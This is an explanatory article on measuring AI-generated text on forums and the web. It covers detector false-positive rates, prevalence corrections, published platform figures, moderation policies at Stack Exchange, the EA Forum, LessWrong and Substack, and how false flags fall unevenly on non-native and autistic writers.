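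### When old posts contain newer text

A post's date doesn't always show when someone wrote its text. A user may have posted a repair guide in 2016 and rewritten it with a chatbot in 2025. The operator should leave out posts that users edited after the cut-off, or take the text from a backup made before it. Bloggers can also choose their own publication dates, and moving a forum to new software may give thousands of posts the wrong date. Server logs and archived copies are more reliable than these dates.

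A label's year can also be later than the year the text was written. Reviewers for the 2023 ICLR conference did most of their work in autumn 2022, before ChatGPT. The detector flagged none of their 14,355 reviews, which is further evidence that its false-positive rate is low.

Automated accounts existed long before language models. Dutta and colleagues argue that bots before 2019 mostly reposted or linked to things people had written, and cite a 2017 University of Cambridge study of Twitter in support. But some bots post reminders or weather reports from a template. If the system flags one of these posts, it may flag thousands of near-identical copies and greatly inflate the measured false positive rate. The operator can exclude known bots from the check, as long as the live system ignores them too.

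The surviving old posts may also contain less spam than incoming posts, because moderators have already deleted much of it. A detector that runs before moderation will process more copied advertisements and other formulaic human text, so its false-positive rate could be higher than the baseline.

### Why the error rate may have changed since

People don't write exactly as they did in 2018. They may have picked up phrases from chatbots, and new members may write differently from old ones. Both could raise the false-positive rate on new posts without changing the baseline measured on old ones. The rate could instead be lower on new posts if a zero-shot detector's language model was trained on the old ones.

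Visokay and colleagues allow for this uncertainty by letting each detector's false-positive rate change after 2021. In their model, a typical change would lower a 4.5% rate to about 2.8% or raise it to about 7.2%. They assume the size of this change because later web pages lack reliable labels. Elazar and Antoniak assume that their error rates stayed the same and acknowledge this as a limitation.

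A more serious problem is that some heuristics look for things that didn't exist before the cut-off. No post from 2018 contains a ChatGPT tracking tag, so a rule that searches for one will have a false-positive rate of zero on the baseline, however often people now paste tagged links into posts they wrote themselves.

Testing on old posts can also underestimate the false positive rate when a heuristic relies on a feature the site added later. Suppose a forum introduced a button for bulleted lists in 2023, and its system flags posts that have both a high detector score and a bulleted list. If hardly any old posts have such lists, the system will flag almost none of them, even if it wrongly flags many posts by people who use the button today. The operator should check when each feature was added, and report the detector's results separately from those of the full system.

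A small sample of new human writing can partly fill the gap. AITDNA, one of the datasets that Visokay and colleagues used, includes 95 texts that recruited authors wrote without AI help. A forum could similarly ask trusted members to write posts under supervision. But even if the system flagged none of 95 independent texts, its false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3%. A sample this small can therefore reveal a large change since the baseline period but can't replace the thousands of old posts.

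### Why a clean baseline says nothing about sensitivity

The old posts can't show how much AI text a system catches, because they contain almost none. A program that never flags anything would produce no false positives on them. The admissions study couldn't meaningfully estimate its detectors' false-negative rates, because it had no data on which later applicants had used AI.

Demetrio and colleagues therefore also tested Binoculars on 81,850 reviews they had generated themselves, and it detected all of them. But they generated every review with GPT-4o models through a single service, ChatPDF, using three simple prompts. Real reviewers may use other models or edit the generated text.

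Binoculars may have missed some real cases. It flagged 0.8% of the reviews for ICLR 2024, while an earlier study cited by Demetrio and colleagues used GPTZero and estimated that about 15% were written with AI assistance. Visokay and colleagues describe the 15% estimate as a lower bound because it subtracts an estimated false-positive rate. Part of the gap may come from GPTZero counting reviews that people wrote and a chatbot polished. The six false flags on old reviews can't show which detector was closer to the truth.

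An operator who tunes a system only on old posts will tend to make it too cautious, because every stricter threshold or extra condition looks like an improvement. The operator also needs to test each change on AI-generated posts. Otherwise, they could settle for a detector like Fast-DetectGPT, which would probably miss nearly every comment by GLM-5.2 at a 1% false-positive rate.

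## Estimating the share of AI-generated text from the flags

If a detector flags 12% of a forum's posts in one month, the actual share of AI-generated posts is probably different, because the detector flags some human posts and misses some AI posts. An operator who knows both error rates can correct for them.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Flags come from the AI posts that the detector catches and the human posts that it gets wrong:

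flagged share = sensitivity × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence)

Collecting the terms that contain prevalence gives:

flagged share − false-positive rate = prevalence × (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Dividing by the last bracket gives the correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for screening tests:

prevalence = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

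The top of the fraction is the excess over what an entirely human forum would produce. The bottom is how far the flagged share would rise if the forum went from entirely human to entirely AI. With 12% flagged, a false-positive rate of 4.5% and a sensitivity of 0.72, the estimate is 0.075 ÷ 0.675, or 11.1%. Other error rates give quite different answers from the same flags:

| False-positive rate | Sensitivity | Estimated prevalence when 12% are flagged |
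|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | 0.72 | 11.1% |
| 4.5% | 0.90 | 8.8% |
| 1% | 0.72 | 15.5% |
| 1% | 0.90 | 12.4% |

The first estimate is close to 12% only by luck, because with those error rates, false flags and misses cancel out when prevalence is about 14%. The detector would flag nearly 6% of posts on a forum where 2% are AI-generated, but only 38% on a forum where half are. Uncorrected flags therefore make differences between platforms look smaller than they are.

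The second row shows how the estimate changes when an operator overrates the detector. Visokay and colleagues calculate that including open Pangram's results on texts from its own training collection would have lowered their estimates of AI text by roughly 20%.

Elazar and Antoniak simplified the formula by assuming that their method missed no AI-generated text, which made the denominator one minus the false-positive rate. In the forum example, this would give 7.9%, which is best read as a minimum. They applied the simplified formula to the estimates from Alpha, the method that counts adjectives, and got 12.9% for computer science review papers in 2023 and 28.2% in 2025. Pangram's commercial detector flagged 7.4% and 43.3% of review papers in the same years. The two methods differ on how fast AI use grew, and the correction can't settle that kind of disagreement. Alpha may have become less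 sensitive as newer models changed their vocabulary, a weakness that Elazar and Antoniak acknowledge.

### Negative estimates and uncertain error rates

If the detector flags 3% of posts and the false-positive rate is 4.5%, the formula gives a prevalence of −2.2%. A negative result can arise by chance, or because the false-positive rate has fallen since the operator measured it, or because the old posts differed from the new ones. For example, Binoculars flagged fewer r/Republican comments from 2024 than from 2019, so a correction based on the 2019 rate would give a negative estimate for the share of AI comments.

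An operator can report a negative estimate as "no AI text detected", with an upper limit, but should keep the negative number when averaging over several communities. Suppose none of 50 communities has any AI text, and by chance half the estimates are 1% and half are −1%. The average is correctly zero. If the operator first changes every negative estimate to zero, the average becomes 0.5%.

The formula also gives unreliable estimates when a detector flags AI and human text at nearly the same rate. The denominator is then close to zero, so small changes in the flagged share produce large changes in the estimate.

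Errors in the two rates don't matter equally. In the forum example, an error of one percentage point in the false-positive rate moves the estimate by 1.3 points, while the same error in sensitivity moves it by less than 0.2. This is because the false-positive rate applies to the 89% of posts that people wrote. If p is the estimated prevalence, f the flagged share, a the false-positive rate and s the sensitivity, the standard error of the estimate is approximately:

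SE(p) = √[SE(f)² + (1 − p)² × SE(a)² + p² × SE(s)²] ÷ (s − a)

Suppose the operator scored 10,000 recent posts, measured the false-positive rate on 2,000 old ones and measured sensitivity on 300 generated ones. The 95% interval for the share of AI-generated posts is then 9.4% to 12.8%. Treating both rates as exact would give 10.2% to 12.1%, which is too narrow.

Even the wider interval covers only sampling error and relies on the rates still holding for today's posts. The forum estimate would be 13.3% if the false-positive rate were 2.8%, and 7.4% if it were 7.2%. Visokay and colleagues allow for drift of this size as typical. The possible drift matters more than the sample size, so scoring another 100,000 posts would not help much.

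A change in the mix of posts can also raise the estimated share of AI text when the real share hasn't changed. Open Pangram wrongly flagged 4.5% of old web pages in English only and 28.5% of those with a second language. At those rates, if a quarter of a site's pages have a second language, the overall false-positive rate is 10.5%. If the proportion later rises to half, the detector will flag 16.5% of pages even if people wrote them all. An operator who still corrected for the old 10.5% rate, with a sensitivity of 0.72, would estimate that 9.8% of the pages were AI-generated. It is safer to correct each type of page separately and then average the results, weighting each type by its share of the site.

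### A model of five million web pages

Visokay and colleagues use a more elaborate version of the same correction. They scored 5,118,347 pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots taken between January 2019 and August 2026. They can't directly observe whether a language model generated or edited a page's text, only whether open Pangram flagged the page and, if it contains English, whether Binoculars did.

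For pages of one type in one snapshot, the model says how common each combination of flags should be. The share flagged by both detectors, for example, is:

share flagged by both = θ × s₁ × s₂ + (1 − θ) × a₁ × a₂

Here θ is the prevalence, s₁ and s₂ are the detectors' sensitivities, and a₁ and a₂ are their false-positive rates. Similar expressions cover pages flagged by only one detector or by neither. The model is Bayesian, so it starts with a range of plausible values for each unknown and narrows those ranges to fit the data. The old pages mainly determine the false-positive rates, and benchmark texts the sensitivities. Because the model estimates all the unknowns together, the prevalence estimate reflects uncertainty about the detectors.

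A page's type depends on its language, length, kind of web address and how prominently other sites link to its domain. Some of the up to 432 types contain few pages, so the model also uses data from similar types when estimating each one. The model lets false-positive rates vary with all four characteristics. It lets sensitivity vary only with the detector and whether the page contains English, because there are too few labelled AI texts to divide further.

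The model allows both error rates to shift once after 2021, but Visokay and colleagues assumed that sensitivity would probably shift less. A typical shift would take sensitivity from 72% to about 67% or 77%. They had to assume this limit because, on recent pages, better detection of AI text looks just like an increase in AI text.

The researchers sampled pages from the most prominent domains more heavily, including all of the top 900 or so in each snapshot, to have enough for comparisons. The last step corrects for this by weighting each type of page by its estimated number in the full snapshot.

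They estimate that about 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, with a 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4%. The share rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. The table shows how much the share varies by type of page.

| Pages in August 2026 | Estimated AI share |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
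| English plus another language | 20.2% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com sites | 29.5% |
| .org sites | 14.6% |
| .edu sites | 6.1% |
| .gov sites | 5.8% |
| Most prominent domains | 11.6% |
| Least prominent domains | 27.5% |

The two least prominent groups of domains, which include many small businesses and personal sites, account for 79% of the growth since December 2021. These differences mostly remain among pages with the same mix of other characteristics. For example, the AI share is 23.6 percentage points higher on .com sites than on .gov sites before this adjustment, and 18.9 points higher after it.

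The rise is convincing, but the interval around 24% is probably too narrow. Open Pangram's sensitivity to English text with any AI involvement ranged from 66% to 100% across benchmarks. With the simple correction, assuming a sensitivity of 90% instead of 72.5% would lower the estimate for English-only pages from 32.8% to about 26%. Pages on the same site also tend to resemble one another beyond the characteristics included in the model. The model doesn't account for this, which usually makes intervals too narrow.

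The estimate depends almost entirely on open Pangram because Binoculars barely separates AI pages from human ones in the fitted model. For pages without English, it depends on open Pangram alone and assumes a sensitivity of 36%, which was measured on text from 2023 language models. If the detector actually catches half of the AI text on those pages, their estimated AI share would be roughly 12% instead of 17%. Other assumptions lower the estimate. For example, the two detectors tend to miss the same AI texts, but the fitted model wrongly treats the lack of a flag from both as extra evidence of human authorship.

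Other web studies give different figures partly because they count different things. Fortune (2026) reports that the Pew Research Center found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of 10,000 web pages from July 2026. Visokay and colleagues describe Pew's result as the uncorrected share of English pages flagged by one detector. Missed text alone is unlikely to explain the gap between 10% and 32.8%, since Pew's detector would have to miss about 70% of AI pages even if it never flagged a human-written page. The studies may also differ on how much AI editing a page must have to be counted.

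The AI share also depends on the age of the pages. Fortune puts it at over a third for pages published since ChatGPT's release, while Pew puts it at 10% for all pages. A web snapshot contains many pages that predate ChatGPT, so its AI share is lower than that of new writing.

### Comparing average scores on Reddit

Ibrahim and Zaki estimated a change in AI text without flagging any posts. They wanted to know whether AI posts were hiding a fall in human posting in Reddit's informational communities. They used hobby communities as controls, reasoning that a chatbot is a poorer substitute for showing other people a knitting project than for asking them for information.

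The method has three steps:

1. Calculate each community's average Fast-DetectGPT score for 2021–22 and for 2024–25, and take the change.
2. Subtract the average change in the hobby communities from the average change in the informational ones.
3. Divide the result by the gap between the average scores of generated posts and human posts.

The second step is called difference-in-differences. If the detector always scores lawyers' prose 0.3 too high, the error is in both periods and cancels out when the researchers calculate the change between them. A change in writing across all of Reddit affects both groups, so it is removed when the researchers subtract one group's change from the other's.

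The third step converts scores into a share of posts. If AI posts score S points higher than human posts on average, replacing a fraction x of human posts with AI posts raises the average by x × S, so dividing the rise by S gives x. The Rogan–Gladen formula applies the same method to flags. It subtracts the false positive rate from the flagged share, then divides by the difference between the flag rates for AI and human text. The main difference is that Ibrahim and Zaki also use the controls to remove drift.

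The table gives the changes in score across 274,411 posts. The last column gives a range because the gap S depends on which of four language models wrote the generated posts.

| Communities | Change in average score | Change relative to hobbies | Extra AI posts, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informational | −0.102 | +0.053 | 2.1 to 3.4 |
| Emotional support | −0.079 | +0.075 | 3.0 to 4.8 |
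| Casual curiosity | −0.031 | +0.123 | 5.0 to 7.9 |
| Hobbies | −0.155 | 0 | 0 |

Scores fell in every group, so the estimate needs controls. Without them, the fall of 0.102 in the informational communities would imply that their share of AI posts dropped by 4 to 7 percentage points, which is impossible because the share started near zero. Changes in vocabulary or in who posts could explain the fall. With the controls, the share of AI posts rose roughly 2 to 3 percentage points more in the informational communities than in the hobby communities.

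The uncertainty is large compared with the result. GPT-4o posts score 2.48 higher than human posts on average, which gives an estimate of 2.1 points, with a 95% interval of 0.2 to 4.1. GLM-5.2 posts are harder to detect. They score 1.56 higher, which gives 3.4 points, with an interval of 0.3 to 6.5. AI posts on Reddit may be harder to detect than these generated posts, for example if people edit them. If they scored only 1.04 higher than human posts on average, the same data would imply 5.1 extra points. The researchers calculate that their results would then be compatible with a hidden 8.3% fall in human posting, the size of the fall that an earlier study reported for Reddit.

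There was no similar rise in comments. Binoculars gave changes of −0.5 and −0.8 percentage points relative to the hobby communities, depending on the model used for the conversion, and both intervals included zero. Fast-DetectGPT gave −5.7 points. But both detectors are poor at detecting comments from some newer models, so such comments could have become more common without changing the estimates much.

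The method can't give the total share of AI posts on Reddit, because the same difference of 2 to 3 percentage points between informational and hobby communities is consistent with very different totals. If AI posts rose from zero to 1% in hobby communities, informational communities would have about 3% to 4%. If they rose from zero to 20% in hobby communities, informational communities would have about 22% to 23%.

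Bias cancels only if it stays constant. If more non-native English speakers joined the informational communities than the hobby ones, and the detector scored their writing as more machine-like, the method would count the change as AI text. Ibrahim and Zaki found serious drift in post numbers when they repeated their analysis at 66 dates before ChatGPT existed, with curiosity communities already losing about 18% of their posts a year relative to hobby communities. A platform using this method could similarly compare detector scores from two periods before 2022 to measure how much the groups drift apart without chatbots.

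### Published shares for Reddit, LinkedIn and other platforms

Most published figures for individual platforms are the share of texts that a detector flagged, not corrected for the detector's errors. The oldest figures in the table below come from *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?*, which ran its OSM-Det detector on about 2.4 million texts from 2022 to 2024. These figures are now mainly of historical interest.

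The newer figures come from two companies that sell detectors and offer browser extensions that label posts as people scroll. Pangram published its results in July 2026. PPC Land reports that they cover 1,002,627 posts from users who agreed to share their data, and that Pangram counted each post once. The rates by platform come from The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop*. *Scrolling through ghosts* (Cui, 2026) gives the figures GPTZero published on December 3, which come from a collection of 43 million posts that its users have scanned since February.

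| | OSM-Det | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | Latest month or two in the data, 2024 | April–June 2026 | July–October 2026 |
| Texts | Collected from the platforms | Seen by consenting users | Scanned by users |
| Minimum length | 150 characters | 50 words | 250 characters on its dashboard |
| Figure given | Share flagged as AI | Share flagged as fully AI, for 50–250 words / over 250 words | Share flagged as AI |
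| LinkedIn | – | 30% / 41% | 42% |
| Medium | 37% | 28% / 31% | – |
| Facebook | – | – | 25% |
| Quora | 20% | – | – |
| X | – | 9% / 29% | 13% |
| Substack | – | 12% / 10% | – |
| Reddit | 2.5% | 3% / 13% | about 5% |
| YouTube | – | – | about 5% |

The OSM-Det paper's headline figure of 39% for Quora is the peak from August 2023. The share had fallen to about 20% by autumn 2024. The Reddit data cover only comments and end in July 2024.

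The correction hardly changes OSM-Det's high figures but greatly reduces the one for Reddit. OSM-Det wrongly flagged 1.82% of human texts on Medium and 1.70% on Reddit. If it caught 98% of AI text, the correction lowers Medium's share from 37.0% to 36.6% and Reddit's from 2.45% to 0.8%. If it caught only half as much, Reddit's share would still be just 1.6%. Before ChatGPT's release, OSM-Det flagged about 1.3% of Reddit comments, less than its measured false-positive rate, so the correction would give a negative share for that period. Most of its Reddit flags in 2024 may therefore have been false.

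False flags probably have less effect on the vendors' figures. The Decoder reports that Pangram claims a false-positive rate of 0.01%, and Jabarian and Imas independently found a rate near zero for an earlier version. Missed texts could have a larger effect. If Pangram caught 85% of fully AI-generated posts and made no false flags, the true share among long LinkedIn posts would be about 48%, not the 41% it flagged.

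Length explains some of the differences between the vendors. Suppose a fifth of the posts that GPTZero scanned had more than 250 words. Pangram's rates would then average 13% on X and 5% on Reddit, the same as GPTZero's figures. But Pangram's rates for LinkedIn are 30% and 41%, so no mix of lengths can produce GPTZero's 42%. The detectors, the months and the users also differ, and the published totals don't show how much each contributes. The length limits may differ as well. GPTZero's dashboard requires at least 250 characters, or about 50 words, but the browser extension may have a different minimum.

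The share of AI text also depends on the kind of post. The Decoder reports that Pangram found 98% of Reddit replies to be human-written, while standalone posts contained AI text far more often. OSM-Det's low Reddit figure comes only from replies, so it doesn't measure how common AI text was in the posts that started the threads.

The extensions measure what their users view, while the OSM-Det study collected texts from the sites themselves. On Medium, articles that OSM-Det flagged received an average of 69 likes, compared with 128 for the others. If readers see fewer of the flagged articles, an extension will measure a lower AI share than a random sample of everything published would show. The drop on Medium from 37% in 2024 to about 30% in 2026 is therefore poor evidence that Medium's writers now use AI less. Similarly, the most prominent web domains have the lowest AI share, so a reader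 who follows links at random would meet less AI text than the 24% average.

Pangram's chief executive told 404 Media that the company wanted to measure how much AI content people see. But its results cover only people who installed an AI detector and agreed to share their data. These users may spend more time on LinkedIn than most people, or follow accounts that discuss AI. eMarketer's *LinkedIn’s AI content boom makes original brand expertise more valuable than ever* reports that LinkedIn supplied a third of Pangram's posts and 62% of those flagged. Pangram's overall AI share of 13.8% would therefore be lower if its users had spent less time on LinkedIn. GPTZero's overall share of 18% has the same problem, so neither is a good estimate for social media as a whole.

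## What platforms do with a flag, and who is wrongly flagged

A researcher counting AI posts can subtract the expected number of false flags, but a platform that acts on each flag will harm some members over posts they wrote themselves. How much harm it does depends on the action it takes.

### Responses, from mild to severe

| Response | What a false flag does | Evidence that could justify it |
|---|---|---|
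| Private signal to moderators | Takes a few minutes of a moderator's time | A detector score alone |
| Scan that a reader chooses to run | Makes a reader distrust the writer, or accuse them in public | A detector score, shown with its known error rate |
| Public label | Puts readers off and may damage the writer's reputation | A high score, and a chance to preview and dispute the label |
| Rejection of a post | Keeps the post off the site unless someone reverses the decision | A very high score and a quick human check |
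| Suspension or ban | Cuts the writer off from the site | Several posts, evidence besides the detector, and a human decision |

The order is approximate because a public label can hurt a well-known writer more than a private rejection hurts a newcomer. The last column is a suggestion, as platforms have no agreed standard.

### Stack Exchange in 2023

Stack Exchange runs a network of question-and-answer sites, including Stack Overflow, and relies on volunteers to moderate them. Stack Overflow banned ChatGPT answers in December 2022, within a week of the program's release, and later let moderators suspend people for a first offence. On May 29, 2023, the company privately told moderators to stop nearly all suspensions for AI use, and it published the full text of that instruction in July (Stack Exchange, 2023).

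The company had run detectors on posts from before ChatGPT, and the detectors flagged 32% of those posts, give or take 6 percentage points. Flagging a post if either of two detectors flagged it raised the rate to around 50%, while requiring both to flag it lowered the rate to about 12%. These results are close to the 54% and 10% expected from two independent detectors that each have a 32% false-positive rate.

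Stack Exchange then misdescribed the 50% figure. It told moderators that if they flagged every post that either detector marked as AI, half the flagged posts could be human-written. But it had tested only human-written posts, so the 50% was the share of those posts that the rule flags. The share of flagged posts that are human-written also depends on how common AI answers are.

In June, Philippe, who led the company's community team, reported a larger test in *GPT on the platform*. His team ran 500 old answers of at least 400 characters through a detector on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, probably OpenAI's old RoBERTa classifier. The detector flagged about 18% of the answers at a threshold of 0.5, 8% at 0.9 and 5% at 0.97. The company wanted to flag fewer than 2% of them, which it achieved only at 0.9975, and it didn't measure how much AI text the detector still caught at that threshold.

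Philippe's team also estimated the number of AI answers from posting behaviour. Stack Exchange saves a draft a few seconds after someone stops typing, so a person who pastes in a finished answer usually leaves fewer drafts than one who types it on the site. Many people write elsewhere and paste their own work, so the number of drafts can't identify an individual AI answer. But a change in the ratio of answers with many drafts to answers with few can show roughly how much pasting has increased. From this ratio, the team estimated that Stack Overflow had about 700 AI answers a week in early 2023 and 70 to 100 by June.

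Suspensions hadn't fallen to match. Among people who posted at least three answers in a week, 6.6% were suspended within three weeks, up from 0.4% before moderators could suspend for AI use. Philippe calculated that if each suspended user had posted exactly three AI answers, there would have been at least 330 such answers a week. He took the gap as evidence that many suspensions were mistakes.

The argument is weaker than it looks because it assumes that each person posted three AI answers, so that about 110 people account for 330 answers. A single AI answer was enough for a suspension, and if each person had posted only one, the total would be about 110, close to the estimate from drafts. Some people may also have started editing pasted answers on the site, which creates more drafts and hides the AI text from the draft-based method. The company had checked that method partly against the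 number of moderator actions in the early months, so it wasn't fully independent of the moderator judgments Philippe used it to question.

Under the May policy, moderators could accept only a user's freely given admission as evidence of AI use. Obvious leftovers, such as a mention of ChatGPT's knowledge cutoff, counted as an admission, but detector scores, writing style and intuition did not. Moderators could still check the quality of a suspiciously fast answer and suspend people who kept posting bad answers, provided they gave quality as the reason for the suspension.

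Moderators objected that the company had tested the wrong thing. A Stack Overflow moderator posting as user162327 wrote that detectors had not been a main factor in removals there, and that most or all moderators didn't use them. If so, the 32% wasn't the moderators' error rate. Stack Exchange believed moderators had trained their instincts on detector results, but hadn't measured how often those instincts were wrong. Philippe said his team couldn't list any confirmed mistakes because it had no reliable way to identify one.

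Later, during negotiations with the company, one of the moderators searched users' replies to warnings and found roughly a hundred posts whose writers had confirmed using AI. Many accusations were therefore right, but we can't calculate an error rate from these replies, because users who hadn't used AI had nothing to confirm and some who had used it presumably denied it.

The policy led to a strike in June. Wu, Ajmani and colleagues (2025), in *AI Didn't Start the Fire*, analysed 2,070 messages from the network's policy forum and interviewed 14 people. They found that the AI policy had set off a conflict over older grievances, especially decisions the company had made without consulting users. The published policy also differed from the company's private instructions, which added to the distrust.

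In August, Stack Exchange withdrew the policy and let moderators act on one strong sign of AI use or several weak ones. If staff ask about a decision, the moderator has to name the signs, so staff can check whether the moderator followed the rule. Suspended users can't check the rule themselves because the company keeps the lists of signs private. Moderators asked for this because publishing the lists would help people avoid detection.

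### Labels, rejections and reader scans in 2026

The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, began labelling posts by detector score on July 3, 2026. It had previously asked writers to disclose AI use. Some wrote unnecessary disclosures after using AI only for research, while others posted low-effort AI text with a note claiming they had edited it substantially. The forum now runs Pangram's detector on each post and either leaves the post unlabelled or labels it "Partly AI-written", "Mostly AI-written" or "~Entirely AI Written".

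The moderators set the boundaries so that some posts with a little AI text should go unlabeled. Writers can see the result before publishing by saving a draft, and can dispute it by email or by reporting their own post. The preview lets a wrongly flagged writer object before readers see the label, but it also lets someone with an AI-written post keep rewording it until the label disappears.

The moderators had already used Pangram privately and called it "remarkably accurate", though they gave no error rates. They chose broad bands so that the system wouldn't depend on precise scores. Bands hide small errors, but a human post that the detector mistakes for a fully generated one will still get the most serious label.

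LessWrong's software rejects posts with high detector scores, and the site requires writers to put AI text in a marked block within a post. The site appears to use Pangram too, because someone on its team suggested a high Pangram score as one test of whether text belongs in such a block. By one user's count, moderators rejected only about a dozen posts by hand for AI writing in six months, while the software made the vast majority of such rejections. Most of these writers can therefore get a human judgment only after the software has rejected their post.

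The people who run LessWrong want its posts to work as testimony. A sentence such as "this result surprised me" is useful to readers only if the writer was surprised, and a language model can write it when nobody was. If a post were labeled half AI-written, readers still wouldn't know which of those sentences to believe.

One regular contributor asked about posts that he dictates, has Google's Gemini rewrite in his own style, and then edits. Read literally, the policy seemed to require a block around each entire post. Moderators told him that four of his posts were fine, partly because they scored 0.0 on the site's detector. If LessWrong uses scores to settle unclear cases, an update to the detector could change what writers may do without anyone changing the policy.

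Substack, a newsletter platform, lets readers decide whether to check a post. *Substack is adding an AI detection feature* (Washenko, 2026) reported in July that the platform was working with Pangram. Readers can scan any post of at least 100 words to see what percentage is AI-generated, according to *Substack's new AI-detection feature has divided its community* (Weinreich, 2026). The feature is divisive because many readers pay for newsletters and may want to know who wrote them, while a screenshot of one wrong result can start a public accusation before any moderator has looked at the post.

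Readers can also scan a writer's whole archive and share only the worst result. Pangram flagged none of the 495 human passages in Epoch AI's test, but its false-positive rate could still be about 0.6%. At that rate, if errors are independent, a writer with 100 human-written posts would have a 45% chance of at least one false flag. At the 0.01% rate that Pangram claims, the chance would be 1%.

### Switching to an open detector

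All three sites therefore seem to depend on one company's commercial detector. An open detector would be much cheaper per post, but a small forum may not save enough to justify running its own server. The savings would matter more on a site that checks millions of comments.

Privacy is a stronger reason to switch for a site like the EA Forum, which scans drafts as well as published posts. To use an outside service, the forum normally has to send it the text, including paragraphs the writer later decides not to publish. A detector on the forum's own server would keep the text there.

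An operator using an open detector can keep the same version and rerun it when someone appeals. A commercial provider may replace its model, making an old result impossible to reproduce. Even with the weights, though, a moderator can't explain the verdict or point to a sentence that proves someone used AI.

The open detector's main disadvantage is its lower accuracy. At the false-positive rates Visokay and colleagues found on old web pages, open Pangram would falsely label about 79 of 1,000 human posts, while the commercial Pangram 4 would probably falsely label none. Moderators could still use the open model to select posts to read, but its scores would be a poor basis for public labels. The Mozilla Foundation notes that Binoculars' developers describe their code as meant for academic use and warn against using any detector without human supervision.

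An operator could run an open detector on every post and pay for a commercial check only on the flagged ones. The open detector then needs a low threshold, because any AI post it misses won't get the commercial check.

### Non-native and autistic writers

Stack Exchange's most serious claim in 2023 was that AI enforcement was biased against people who don't speak English as their first language. It cited research in which detectors flagged 45% to 80% of texts by such writers. It also compared each country's share of AI suspensions with its share of activity on the site. The ratio was 3.6 for Pakistan, 2.7 for Bangladesh and 1.75 for India, but 0.6 for the United States.

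Those ratios don't prove bias, because people in some countries may have used ChatGPT more, as one user pointed out in reply. Stack Exchange could have tested the detectors by comparing their false-positive rates across countries on posts written before ChatGPT's release. ChatGPT use couldn't explain a gap in those rates, so the likely causes would have been the detectors or differences in what people wrote about. The company published no such comparison.

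*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 open detectors on 135,389 documents by non-native English writers. Each document came from a professional editing service in two versions, the original and one edited by a native speaker. Comparing them shows how style affects the score when the author and subject stay the same. The table shows the percentage of documents from 2018 to 2022 that five of the detectors flagged.

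| Detector | Original | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 93.1 | 93.9 |
| RADAR | 88.3 | 86.4 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2 | 31.6 |
| MAGE classifier | 16.7 | 7.6 |
| Binoculars | 0.0 | 0.1 |

Across all 13 detectors, the false-flag rate for the original documents ranged from 0% to 100%. Human editing would have made a false flag from Fast-DetectGPT more likely and one from the MAGE classifier less likely. A forum therefore can't assume that polished English protects people from false flags or causes them.

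Park and colleagues had no comparison group of native writers, so their results don't show how much worse non-native writers fare. They also converted every detector's score to a scale from 0 to 1 and used a threshold of 0.5 throughout, which can make a usable detector look much worse than it is. Binoculars' low rate could mean that it flags few texts of any kind at this threshold, and the test included no AI texts to check this. One of the three researchers works for the editing service, which may have an interest in how detectors score edited text.

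Some evidence also suggests that detectors flag autistic people's writing more often. *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) compared posts from 13 Reddit communities about autism with posts from 12 general ones that had a similar style, such as personal stories and requests for advice. Across 59,947 posts, each by a different author, OpenAI's RoBERTa detector flagged 1.9% of those from the autism communities and 1.5% of the others.

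Posts in the autism communities were shorter on average, and the detector flagged short posts more often. Chambers and Kelley therefore repeated the test on 33,216 longer posts, each cut to 300 words. The detector flagged 1.7% of the posts from the autism communities and 1.2% of the others, so length didn't explain the gap. After adjusting for features such as sentence length and perplexity, the odds of a flag were 50% higher for posts from the autism communities.

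The difference is about five posts in every 1,000, and its cause is unclear. Perplexity was about the same in both groups, which doesn't support the belief some people hold that autistic writing looks more predictable to a detector. The subjects of the posts may have contributed. The researchers guessed who was autistic from where people posted, and any autistic writers in the general group would tend to make the measured gap too small. Some posts were from as late as 2024, so a few of the flags may have been correct.

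Neither study tested a commercial detector, so they don't show whether Pangram has the same problems on the EA Forum, LessWrong or Substack. Chambers and Kelley note that Turnitin, which sells AI detection to schools, reported a significant gap between native and non-native writers only for texts under 300 words. Many forum posts are shorter than that, so length may matter on these platforms too.

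RoBERTa's results also show that a false-positive rate published for one site is a poor guide to the rate on another. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector flagged under 2% of the Reddit posts but 93% of the unedited academic documents. The kind of writing probably explains some of this difference, but the gap is so large that the researchers may also have used different versions of the model or converted its output differently.

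### How a good average hides a bad rate

A small group can have a very high false-positive rate without affecting the site's average much. Suppose a forum has 10,000 human posts, and one in ten comes from a group whose writing the detector handles badly:

| Writers | Human posts | False-positive rate | False flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most members | 9,000 | 0.5% | 45 |
| The small group | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
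| Everyone | 10,000 | 1.45% | 145 |

The small group writes 10% of the human posts but receives 69% of the false flags. An operator who looked only at the last row might miss this and accept the detector. If errors are independent, someone in the small group who writes 20 posts has an 88% chance of at least one false flag, compared with 10% for other members.

A flag is also weaker evidence against people in the small group. Suppose 5% of the posts in each group are AI-generated and the detector catches 72% of them. Then about 88% of the flags on most members' posts are correct, but only 27% of the flags on the small group's posts are. A moderator who treats all flags alike will therefore make most of the false accusations against the small group.

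Most forums don't know which members are autistic or what language they grew up speaking. An operator can test old posts by country or by section of the site, as Dutta and colleagues did with political communities, or ask volunteers from the affected groups to contribute old writing. The operator shouldn't use members' posts to build a list of those who seem autistic. Chambers and Kelley kept their dataset private because it could be misused, even though it contained no identifying information about users.

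### The argument over acting on flags

The strongest reason to act is that AI text wastes readers' time. EA Forum moderators describe posts that look worth reading but contain hardly any ideas. Downvotes help only after several people have read such a post. If moderators can't act, users may also conclude they can safely ignore a ban on AI text.

Stack Exchange's 2023 policy contained a reasonable reply to this argument. Moderators can remove a bad answer because it is bad, without accusing anyone of using AI. This works well when mistakes are easy to see, but less well when an expert needs half an hour to find the error in an answer a chatbot wrote in ten seconds. It also doesn't help on LessWrong, where it matters whether a person had the experience that a post describes.

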